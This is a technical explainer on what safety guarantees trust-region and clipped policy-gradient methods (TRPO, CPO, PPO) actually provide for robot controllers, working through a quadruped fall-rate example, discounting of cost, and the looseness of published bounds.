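# Safety guarantees for policy-gradient reinforcement learning in physical systems

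## How a policy-gradient controller learns and what it can mean for it to be safe

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. A computer runs the controller, scores the resulting behaviour, and changes the controller's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used two of these methods, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train controllers for legged robots, drones and robot hands, usually in a simulator first and then on the machine. In their ordinary form, both methods optimise only the score. A safety guarantee is a separate claim that, under certain assumptions, a specified kind of harm will not happen, or will happen no more often than a specified rate.

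### States, actions, reward and discounting

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each time step the machine is in some state, which for a robot means its posture, joint angles and velocities, and the controller sends an action to the motors. The machine then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward function returns a number. The policy, here a neural network, maps what the machine senses to an action or a probability distribution over actions. Real sensors measure only part of the state. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the same algorithms still run on sensor readings, though the missing information can reduce performance somewhat.

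The goal of training is to maximise the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards carry less weight. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end and favours early rewards over distant, less certain ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

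As an example, suppose a four-legged robot has twelve motorised joints and a policy that issues 50 commands a second. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and the discount factor is 0.99. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The owner requires fewer than one fall in 1,000 episodes, or about five and a half hours of walking.

A rate of 50 commands a second and a discount factor of 0.99 are ordinary settings. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a PPO policy trained with both for the Unitree Go1, a commercial quadruped with twelve actuated joints. The quadruped policies in *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) use the same values, and *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) uses the same discount factor with a slightly slower command rate.

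### One round of training

Each round of training starts by collecting data. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, 4,096 simulated robots each take 24 steps under the current policy, which gives 98,304 steps, or about 33 minutes of robot time. The computer records every state, action and reward.

Next it estimates the advantage of each action taken, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. Because V is not known exactly, a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. The simplest advantage estimate is reward + γV(next state) − V(current state), using the critic's predictions for V. This estimate varies little, but the critic's errors bias it. Summing real rewards over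 many steps removes most of that bias but adds noise. PPO implementations usually blend estimates over several horizons, and a second parameter (0.95 in all three quadruped papers) sets the mix.

Then comes the update. The policy gradient is an estimate, from sampled behaviour, of how to change the policy's parameters θ to raise its expected reward. For each recorded action the computer finds the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable, multiplies it by the advantage, and averages over the batch:

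θ_new = θ + α × average of [A(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, and α is the step size. The update makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. PPO takes several such steps on each batch, with a modified objective. It then discards the data, because they describe the old policy's behaviour, and runs the new policy. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* repeats this cycle up to 3,000 times for each motion, or about 68 days of robot time.

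The algorithm estimates every quantity in the round from a finite batch. A theorem that assumes exact advantages therefore applies to a somewhat different procedure, and extending it to this one takes further work.

### Random actions, and two measures of how far a policy has moved

A joint angle can take any value in a range, so the policy cannot list a probability for each one. Controllers usually use a Gaussian policy instead, which draws each joint's command from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean, and either the network or a separate parameter supplies the standard deviation. When an action has a positive advantage, the training update moves the mean towards that action. The update also narrows the distribution if the action was within one standard deviation of the mean, and widens it if the action was further away.

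The machine explores through these random draws, which are also a hazard. Twelve joints over 1,000 steps make 12,000 draws an episode. About 32 of them will land more than three standard deviations from the mean, and roughly half of all episodes will contain a draw more than four standard deviations out. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), four robotics researchers warn that exploration of this kind can break constraints on a real robot, often causing a major system failure. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that implementations commonly clip or squash the draws into the allowed range. This keeps every joint command within the actuator's limits, but the robot can still fall over.

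After training, engineers often turn the noise off and send the mean action. This is a different policy from the one that produced the training statistics, and usually a steadier one, so a measured fall rate applies only to the version that was running.

One measure of how far an update has moved the policy is the probability ratio, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, or the ratio of probability densities if actions are continuous. Suppose the old policy's mean for one joint is 0, the new mean is 0.5, and both standard deviations are 1. A recorded action of 1 then has a ratio of about 1.46, and an action of −1 has a ratio of about 0.54. When the joints have independent Gaussians, their ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.05 on each of twelve joints gives about 1.8 for the whole command. PPO reweights old data by this ratio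 and clips the ratio.

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: the average, over actions drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio between them. For two Gaussians with means μ₁, μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ it is

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − 1/2

In Santana's example, the KL divergence is 0.13 when the first Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the second has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.3. Swapping them gives 0.21, so anyone who limits the KL divergence between two policies has to specify which comes first.

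If the joints are independent, their divergences add. The three quadruped papers all aim for a KL divergence of about 0.01 per update. If all twelve means move equally and the standard deviations don't change, each mean can shift by only 4% of its standard deviation. This is a very cautious limit on changes to the commands, but both measures compare only distributions over commands and don't account for what the robot's body does next.

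### Three requirements that all go by the name of safety

The most common formal requirement is a limit on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard model in which a policy maximises reward while its expected cost stays under a limit. The cost is a number charged for unsafe events, and the cost limit d is the most of it that a policy may incur in expectation. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraint as

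E[ C₀ + γ_c C₁ + γ_c² C₂ + … ] ≤ d

where Cₜ is the cost at step t and γ_c is a discount factor for cost, separate from the one for reward. Part of the appeal is convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so the same critics and gradients can handle it, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain.

An expected-cost limit suits harm that builds up and averages out, such as gear wear or electricity use across a fleet. It suits a single disaster less well, because an average of one unit of harm per episode can mean one unit in every episode or 100 units in one episode out of 100. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative limits with an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. If the limit applied only to average consumption, the car could meet it and still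 run out of charge on many trips.

For the battery, and for the robot's falls, the natural requirement is a limit on the probability of failure:

P(the machine enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode) ≤ δ

"Fewer than one fall in 1,000 episodes" is a statement of this form, with δ = 0.001. This form suits collisions, falls and other events where a single occurrence is a complete failure. It is hard to train on directly because each episode gives only a single yes or no. When Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues used it to train robot policies in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning tended to stall. They proved their results for both probability and cumulative limits, but ran their humanoid and drone experiments with a cumulative cost.

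A rule that applies at every step is stricter. It requires the cost of the current state and action to stay below a threshold, with probability 1, in every state the machine reaches. It suits limits that the controller can check immediately and that nobody is willing to compromise on, such as motor torque, joint angle or speed near a person. Wachi and colleagues expect such rules to bring more safety and usually less reward. The rule is too strict for falls. If a hard enough shove can topple the robot, no policy can guarantee that it never falls, unless the guarantee assumes a limit on how hard the shove can be.

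Step rules can also permit actions that make a later violation unavoidable. A robot running at a wall obeys "do not touch the wall" at every step until it is too close to stop, and then no action can prevent a collision. The Robohub researchers, whose own method enforces constraints step by step, acknowledge this weakness with the example of prey that avoids each predator in a pack but still gets trapped. Safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace it if it could lead to a violation, therefore have to look ahead.

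Meeting one requirement sometimes guarantees meeting another. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the undiscounted expected count also limits the probability. This limit is often stricter than necessary. If one episode in 10,000 contains 50 unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the expected count is 0.005 but the failure probability is only 0.0001. In the quadruped example, the two numbers are equal because a fall ends the episode, so each episode has at most one unsafe step.

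*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability limit with a limit on an average over time steps, and shows that meeting the average limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a robot that enters a forbidden zone for exactly one time step in each 1,000-step episode is outside the zone 99.9% of the time but violates the rule in every episode.

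### How discounting hides late falls

With no discount on cost, the expected cost is the probability of a fall, so the CMDP expresses the quadruped's requirement exactly. Many implementations, however, discount cost at the same rate as reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the discounted cost, so a policy that falls at step 500 in every episode satisfies a limit of 0.01.

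Setting the limit at 0.001, to match the one-in-1,000 requirement, does not repair this.

| Step of the fall | Time | Discounted cost | Share of episodes that may end this way under a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 2 s | 0.37 | 1 in 366 |
| 300 | 6 s | 0.049 | 1 in 49 |
| 500 | 10 s | 0.0066 | about 1 in 7 |
| 700 | 14 s | 0.0009 | all of them |

Suppose a clock has a 1% chance of stopping at each step. The chance that it is still running at step t is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected discounted cost is the probability that the robot falls before the clock stops. On average the clock stops after 100 steps, or two seconds, so the constraint mostly covers the first few of the 20 seconds of walking that the owner asked about.

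Mestres and colleagues give a general bound on how much discounting can weaken the safety guarantee. For their cumulative cost, discounting multiplies the guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability by a factor that depends on γ and the episode length. With 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the factor is about 2,300, so a target of 0.001 becomes a limit of 2.3, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. The bound describes the worst case, with failures bunched at the end of the episode, and Mestres and colleagues report that their policies were much safer in practice than the theory guaranteed. They also found that training went better with a discount than without. Still, a gait that slowly drifts off balance produces the late falls that the discounted constraint misses, and a reader of a safety claim cannot tell from the discounted cost whether the policy has that fault.

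Tightening d enough to make the worst case safe would require a limit of about 0.00000004, which is too small to check with any realistic batch of episodes. It is better to give cost its own discount factor. With a factor of 0.9999, a fall on the last step still adds 0.90 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.0009 meets the one-in-1,000 requirement whenever the fall occurs. Removing the discount on cost is simpler still, but the cost critic must then predict a sum over the whole episode and needs the time remaining as an input. Either way, anyone judging a claim of this kind should ask for the fraction of episodes that ended in a fall.

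### Which policies a guarantee covers

Training produces a series of policies, and a safety guarantee may cover all of them or only the last. Wachi and colleagues classify the published algorithms by which of these guarantees they have. Most of those that guarantee safety during training enforce step rules. Their table lists no safety guarantee, during training or after convergence, for most of the expected-cost methods available in open-source libraries, although several of these methods work well in experiments.

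When a controller is trained in a simulator, only the final policy's safety matters, because a simulated fall breaks nothing. On hardware, the safety of every policy run during training matters, and even a strong guarantee allows some falls. The 3,000 training rounds in *Unleashing Infinite Motion* amount to about 295,000 of the quadruped's episodes. If every policy fell exactly once in 1,000 episodes, the robot would fall about 295 times before training ended.

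A guarantee for the whole series of updates also has more chances to fail. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in a run of K updates stays close to its safety limit, but the probability of failure grows in proportion to K. The number of episodes their theorem requires per update grows at least in proportion to the number of policy parameters, and a network the size of the one in *Unleashing Infinite Motion* has more than 160,000. Their experiments did not meet that requirement, so the theorem does not explain the low violation rates they observed during training, though those rates are good evidence about the tasks they tested.

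A controller can also change after approval. An operator may retrain the quadruped for a heavier load, or let it keep learning in the field, and each update produces an untested policy. The controller can change even when the network stays the same. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* reports that a policy trained at 50 commands a second moved the robot better on hardware at 100, but any fall rate measured at 50 describes a different closed loop. When the network is updated, the old test results carry over only to the extent that the difference between the old and new policies' behaviour is bounded. TRPO's theory attempts to provide such a bound.

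## Working out what a trust region guarantees

TRPO limits each update to a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the algorithm to accept, with closeness usually measured by KL divergence. The idea is that a policy that acts almost like the old one should perform almost like it too. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a theorem about reward, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proved a version that also covers cost. The derivation shows why both theorems, though correct, are too weak to rule out any fall rate at the settings engineers normally use.

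### Comparing two policies

Write J(π) for the expected return of the old policy π, and π′ for the new policy. The performance-difference identity, which Schulman and colleagues take from earlier work by Sham Kakade and John Langford, gives the exact difference between them:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γ A(s₁, a₁) + γ² A(s₂, a₂) + … ], with states and actions from runs of π′

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, which is the average of reward + γV(next state) − V(current state). When these terms are summed with discounting, the γV(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, and so on. This leaves the new policy's return minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) averages to J(π), which gives the identity. The identity also holds for cost, where a positive advantage means more harm than usual.

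It follows that a new policy cannot do worse than the old one if its actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state. Schulman and colleagues point out that with estimated advantages some states will nearly always miss this condition. There is also a practical difficulty, which is that the identity needs the states that the new policy visits, and the new policy has not run yet. TRPO therefore uses a surrogate, which keeps the old policy's states and changes only the actions:

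L(π′) = J(π) + E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γ A(s₁, a₁) + … ], with states from runs of π and actions from π′

The computer can estimate the surrogate L from old data by weighting each recorded action by its probability ratio. When π′ equals π, L and the true return J have the same value and the same slope. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises J, but the slopes alone don't determine how small the step has to be.

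### How small changes in action grow into large errors

The surrogate becomes inaccurate when the new policy takes the robot into states that the old one rarely visited. To bound the error, Schulman and colleagues use the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in a state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. From here on, α is the largest such distance in any state, not the step size. In every state, a computer can use shared random numbers to draw an action from each policy so that the two actions agree with probability at least 1 − α.

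Now imagine two copies of the robot that start in the same state and share all their random numbers, one running the old policy and one the new. By step t they have disagreed at least once with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is no more than αt. Until they disagree they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error. After that, the surrogate may use the wrong state's advantage. The new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2αε in size, where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, so confusing two states costs at most 4αε. Multiplying the two gives an error of at most 4α²εt at step t. With discounting, the sum of tγᵗ over all steps is γ/(1 − γ)², so the total error is at most

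4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. It is squared because the robot can leave its old path at any of roughly 100 steps, and each departure can affect roughly 100 later ones. The distance α is squared because the surrogate is correct for a single departure. An advantage includes everything that follows when the robot takes one unusual action and then returns to the old policy, so an error requires at least two departures.

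A simplified version of the quadruped shows how much harm two departures from the old policy can do. Suppose the robot can lunge, gaining a little speed but ending up off balance for one step. The old policy lunges once in a million steps and then almost always recovers. The new policy lunges on 0.9% of steps and recovers only half the time. Off-balance states are so rare in the old data that the surrogate, without discounting, predicts about 5 falls in 10,000 episodes, which meets the owner's requirement. The new policy actually falls in about 99% of episodes, even though the average KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is only 0.009.

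A Gaussian policy has less freedom than this. If a lunge requires a sample 4.75 standard deviations from the mean on one joint, a KL divergence of 0.01 can raise the frequency of lunges from one in a million to at most about ten in a million. Recovery can still get much worse, because off-balance states hardly count towards the average divergence. If it does, the robot falls in about 5 in 1,000 episodes, five times what the owner allows.

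### TRPO's bound

Subtracting the largest possible error from the surrogate gives TRPO's bound:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

Since α² is never more than the largest KL divergence in any state, L minus 4εγ/(1 − γ)² times that divergence is a lower bound on the new policy's expected return. An algorithm can maximise this bound at each update. The bound equals J(π) for the old policy, so its maximum is at least J(π), and the expected return never goes down, however many updates the algorithm makes. TRPO is known for this "monotonic improvement".

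By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.01 allows α to be as large as 0.07. With γ = 0.99, the possible error is then 198ε, but the surrogate can rise by at most 2αε/(1 − γ), or 14ε. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that such an update is an improvement, however good it looks in the data. An earlier line in Schulman and colleagues' proof gives a tighter bound of about 25ε on the error, which is still more than 14ε.

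The headline bound can certify an update only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar radius for the theory's trust region, (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 at the same γ. At γ = 1 this radius is zero, so the theory permits no update.

### Limits on lost reward and excess cost

Achiam and colleagues replaced the largest distance between the policies with an average over the states the old policy visits, which is closer to what the code controls. They consider updates that maximise the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a limit, written κ here because δ already stands for a failure probability. The old policy is always one of the candidates, with a surrogate gain of zero. The chosen policy therefore has a gain of zero or more, and only the error can make things worse. Their Proposition 1 bounds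 the loss:

J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) − √(2κ) γ ε′ / (1 − γ)²

Here πₖ is the policy after k updates, and ε′ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions in that state. This rule can lower the return, unlike TRPO's penalised objective, and the proposition bounds the decrease.

Proposition 2 applies to constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which also requires the surrogate for expected cost to stay below the cost limit d:

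J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2κ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

J_C is the expected discounted cost, and ε_C is the same quantity as ε′ with cost advantages in place of reward advantages. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε_C. Suppose ε_C is only 0.01, meaning that the new policy's actions change the expected cost by at most 0.01 in any state. The proposition then allows an excess of 14. The quadruped's cost cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not constrain it. In the lunging example ε_C is 0.5, because an off-balance robot falls half the time.

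| Discount factor for cost | Effective horizon at 50 steps a second | Excess cost allowed with κ = 0.01 | κ needed for an excess of 0.01 if ε_C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 s | 13 ε_C | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 2 s | 1,400 ε_C | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.995 | 4 s | 5,600 ε_C | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999 | 20 s | 141,000 ε_C | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.9999 | 200 s | 14 million ε_C | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Achiam and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 and κ = 0.01 in their experiments. The last row is the setting that accounts for late falls, and its bound is 10,000 times looser than the bound at 0.99.

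The last column is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds ε_C fixed even though ε_C shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. ε_C is at most 2α times the largest cost advantage, and for falls that advantage is at most 1. If the KL limit holds in every state, and not only on average, the excess is at most 2κγ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800κ when γ is 0.99. For this bound to be 0.01, κ must be about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

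This is 100 times looser than the table's figure but still 20,000 times stricter than usual practice. The distance a policy's mean can move in one update grows with the square root of κ, so reaching the same final policy would take at least 141 times as many updates. For the training run in *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, 68 days of robot time would become about 26 years. That might be feasible in a simulator with 4,096 robots, but not on a single machine.

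### Tighter bounds

Most later improvements deal with the squared horizon. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) replaces one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how long a difference in the current state affects later states. If a gait absorbs every disturbance within about ten steps, the coefficient is around 10 instead of 100, and 1,400 drops to about 140. The improvement disappears for falls that end an episode, because a fallen robot and an upright one stay different for the rest of the episode, which puts the coefficient back near 1/(1 − γ).

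Their bound also stays finite as γ approaches 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the older bounds go to minus infinity in this limit, even after rescaling by 1 − γ. An owner who cares about average wear per hour therefore needs a separate theorem, such as the one in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025).

The newest results come from work on language models, where a run is a sequence of T tokens with no discounting. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the effective horizon with T and bounds the error by 2T(T − 1)α² times the largest reward. The argument also applies to robots, since the physics is the same under both policies. For the quadruped, with 1,000 steps and a KL divergence of up to 0.01 in every state, the error bound is 9,990, although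 the cost cannot exceed 1.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tightens this bound in two ways. First, the probability that the two policies have reached different states cannot exceed 1, so the error at each step stops growing. Second, KL divergences add up over steps, while total variation distance grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence. For small updates, the total error then grows with T^1.5 instead of T².

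In their example of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the bound falls from 1,677 to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known. Both results still exceed the largest possible reward in that example, which is 1. For the quadruped, the same method lowers the bound from 9,990 to about 264. The method does help with very small updates. It guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.01 with a KL limit of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the older bound requires a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁸.

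Methods built specifically for safety also have this problem. The worst-case bound in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) still contains the error term from Proposition 2, with the same squared horizon.

### From the theorem to the code

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm differs from their theorem. They replaced the penalty, which made the steps far too small, with a fixed limit on KL divergence, usually 0.01. They applied this limit to the average over sampled states because enforcing it in every state is impractical. They could test the stricter limit only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly and otherwise did about as well.

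Achiam and colleagues' bounds justify using the average KL divergence, but they still depend on a maximum over states through ε_C. *Align and Filter* (2026) notes that this kind of maximum is hard to evaluate. Li and colleagues prove that the average cannot replace it, using an example much like the lunging robot. In their example, a state with a KL divergence of 1 that the old policy visits with probability p adds only p to the average, and p can be arbitrarily small.

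The code doesn't solve the optimisation problem exactly either. It treats the surrogate as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, computes a step from those approximations, and then shrinks the step until the sampled surrogate improves and the sampled KL divergence is within the limit. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, object that a linear objective always puts the step at the edge of the trust region. The code therefore tries the largest step it can, although the theory favours small ones. They add that in many continuous-control tasks the return is such a jagged function of the parameters that its gradient may not exist.

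Both theorems also ignore sampling error. Suppose the quadruped falls in 1 episode in 1,000. A batch of 98,304 steps is equivalent to about 98 episodes, so roughly nine batches in ten contain no fall. In those batches every recorded cost is zero, and the only information about falls is what the cost critic learned earlier.

### What the exact theorem leaves out

Even with perfect estimates, TRPO's theorem covers only reward, and a policy can earn more reward while doing more harm. Suppose the quadruped earns about 1 per step, for a discounted return of about 100. Doubling its fall rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000 lowers expected return by at most 0.1, while a gait that earns 1% more per step raises it by about 1. An update that does both therefore increases expected return, so the theorem allows it and an optimiser should make it, unless the reward includes a large enough penalty for falling.

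Proposition 2 bounds cost directly, but only in expectation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adapts the CPO analysis to limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability using only the mean and variance of the cost. This helps with costs that build up over a run but changes little for the quadruped's falls, where the undiscounted expected cost is already a probability. The paper's worst-case bounds still contain the squared horizon and, like CPO's, leave out estimation error.

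Small losses can also add up, because Proposition 1 allows a loss of reward at every update. Over 3,000 updates, the total allowed loss is the sum of 3,000 such terms. The cost bound doesn't accumulate this way, because each CPO update starts again from the current policy's expected cost. However, the bound depends on the correct value of that cost, and the code only has an estimate.

Finally, the starting policy may be unsafe. Proposition 2 assumes that the trust region contains at least one policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit. If an untrained network makes the robot fall over at once, its trust region will usually contain no such policy. CPO then takes a recovery step chosen only to reduce cost, which Proposition 2 does not cover. Neither proposition covers the move from simulator to hardware, because both compare two policies in the same environment.

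*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) concludes that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. The arithmetic supports this conclusion at practical step sizes.

### What trust regions are good for

Trust regions are still useful, because limiting the step size prevents some collapses. In simulation, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, a very similar method that uses a fixed penalty instead of a fixed KL limit. Even with its step size tuned, the natural gradient never got a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker to move forward, while TRPO learned both gaits. They also report that without the final check on each step, TRPO occasionally took a large step that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance". Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept costs close to their limits in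 practice, although its bound is thousands of times too loose to explain this.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the trust region. When Wang and colleagues trained the critic more in each round, the plain policy gradient, which has no trust region, matched or beat PPO on standard simulated control tasks. They found no clear link between staying inside a trust region and improving. They measured return on benchmarks, so their results don't settle whether trust regions reduce falls, but they are a good reason to doubt the argument that a controller is safe because its updates were small.

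The bound is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. Long horizons, slow recovery from disturbances and large changes in rarely visited states all make an update riskier. An engineer can address the last of these by starting some training episodes in those states. Suppose one episode in ten starts with the quadruped off balance. A batch then contains about ten such starts, and the surrogate for the lunging policy predicts a fall rate of about 5%, up from 0.05%. With a cost limit of 0.001, the algorithm would now reject the update.

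## Checking whether clipping keeps updates small

PPO replaces TRPO's explicit limit on KL divergence with a change to the objective called clipping. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced clipping in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to get TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps, which are simpler to program. Clipping discourages large updates but doesn't prevent them. The robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes it as "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee".

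### What the clipped objective does

Let ρ be the probability ratio of a recorded action and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the batch average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A )

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for c is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The effect of a sample on the gradient depends on the sign of its advantage and on where its ratio lies:

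| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises the action's probability | Raises the action's probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Lowers the action's probability | Lowers the action's probability |

Inside the clipping range, each sample contributes the same gradient as in TRPO's surrogate. Outside it, a sample contributes no gradient if the update has moved the action's probability in the intended direction. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the sample keeps its full gradient, which pushes the probability back. The minimum in the formula preserves this correction and keeps the clipped objective at or below the unclipped one, which is why Schulman and colleagues call it pessimistic. However, the unclipped objective is only an estimate from old data, so the clipped one is not a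 lower bound on the new policy's return.

When clipping removes a sample's gradient, the sample stops pushing the ratio away from 1 but doesn't pull it back. For example, if the policy for one joint has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the recorded action is 1 with an advantage of 1, the gradient with respect to the mean is 1. A step size of 0.5 then moves the mean to 0.5 and the ratio to about 1.45. PPO's objective is now flat for this sample, so the ratio stays there unless something else moves it.

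Clipping could not have prevented that step. At the start of each update the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does not affect the first gradient step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the size of the step therefore depends on the slope of the surrogate and on the optimiser, and that the policy can end up arbitrarily far outside the trust region.

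Later steps can make an overshoot worse, because all samples share one network. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that a small step pushes an already clipped ratio further out whenever the gradient from the rest of the batch points that way. In a count over a million samples, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum can also push the ratio further out, because they keep applying gradients from before the sample was clipped.

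The objective also contains only the recorded actions. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that the probabilities of all other actions can drift beyond the trust region. The policy can also drift in states that the batch doesn't contain. The lunging quadruped from the last section was off balance about once in a million steps under its old policy, so nine batches in ten contain no off-balance state. Those batches contain no ratios to clip for the robot's recovery, but any change to the network's weights can still alter how it recovers.

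### Why ratios and KL divergence disagree

Suppose an update shifts the mean of each of the quadruped's twelve joint commands by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each joint adds 0.1²/2 to the KL divergence, for a total of 0.06. The log of the ratio for the whole command is then normally distributed with mean −0.06 and standard deviation 0.35. About 32% of recorded commands have a ratio below 0.8 and 24% have one above 1.2, so 56% are outside the clipping range. In a batch of 98,304 steps, the largest ratio would be about 4.

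This is a modest change to the robot's commands, but most of the ratios still fall outside the clipping range because the small changes on twelve joints multiply. Even at a KL divergence of 0.01, the target in the three quadruped papers, about 15% of ratios fall outside it. A ratio of 4 therefore doesn't prove that an update is bad on a machine with many joints.

A probability ratio near 1 doesn't prove that an update was small. If an update moves the mean of a joint's action from 0 to 2 while the standard deviation stays at 1, a recorded action of 1 is as likely as before, so its ratio is exactly 1. But the KL divergence is 2, which is 200 times the usual target. Wang and colleagues prove that for Gaussian policies, the KL divergence in a state has no upper limit even when the sampled ratio is within the clipping range.

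If the ratios of all actions in all states stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance between the old and new policies would be at most 0.1 in every state. A distance of 0.1 is still about 20 times too large for TRPO's bound to certify an update at a discount factor of 0.99.

### What experiments measured

The original evidence for clipping was strong. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated control tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. Without either, the score was −0.39, because training on one task made the policy much worse than random.

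Engstrom and colleagues then measured the updates on a simulated humanoid. The largest ratio in the batch kept exceeding the clipping range throughout training. In runs with tuned settings, the average KL divergence still stayed low, at about the level TRPO allowed. The results were similar on held-out trajectories, though ordinary trajectories contain few of the rare states that matter most for falls.

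They also trained PPO without clipping. After tuning, it did about as well as standard PPO on two of three tasks and 13% worse on the third. The tuned learning rates were five to eight times smaller without clipping than with it, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the score of −0.39. Clipping apparently lets engineers use larger steps, and using smaller steps can have much of the same effect as clipping.

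Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, measured ratios on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. At the settings where PPO performed best, a clipping range of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell during training, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. The ratios grew without bound as the number of passes over each batch increased.

The depth of the network matters too. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest average deviation of a batch's ratios from 1 in each run. With three-layer networks, PPO's deviation was below 0.25 on four of six tasks and above 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it was between 113 and 4,019 on all six, and the return was lower on every task. For fresh actions drawn from the old policy, the expected deviation can't exceed 2, so averages in the thousands suggest that the new policy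 had concentrated its probability on the particular actions in the batch.

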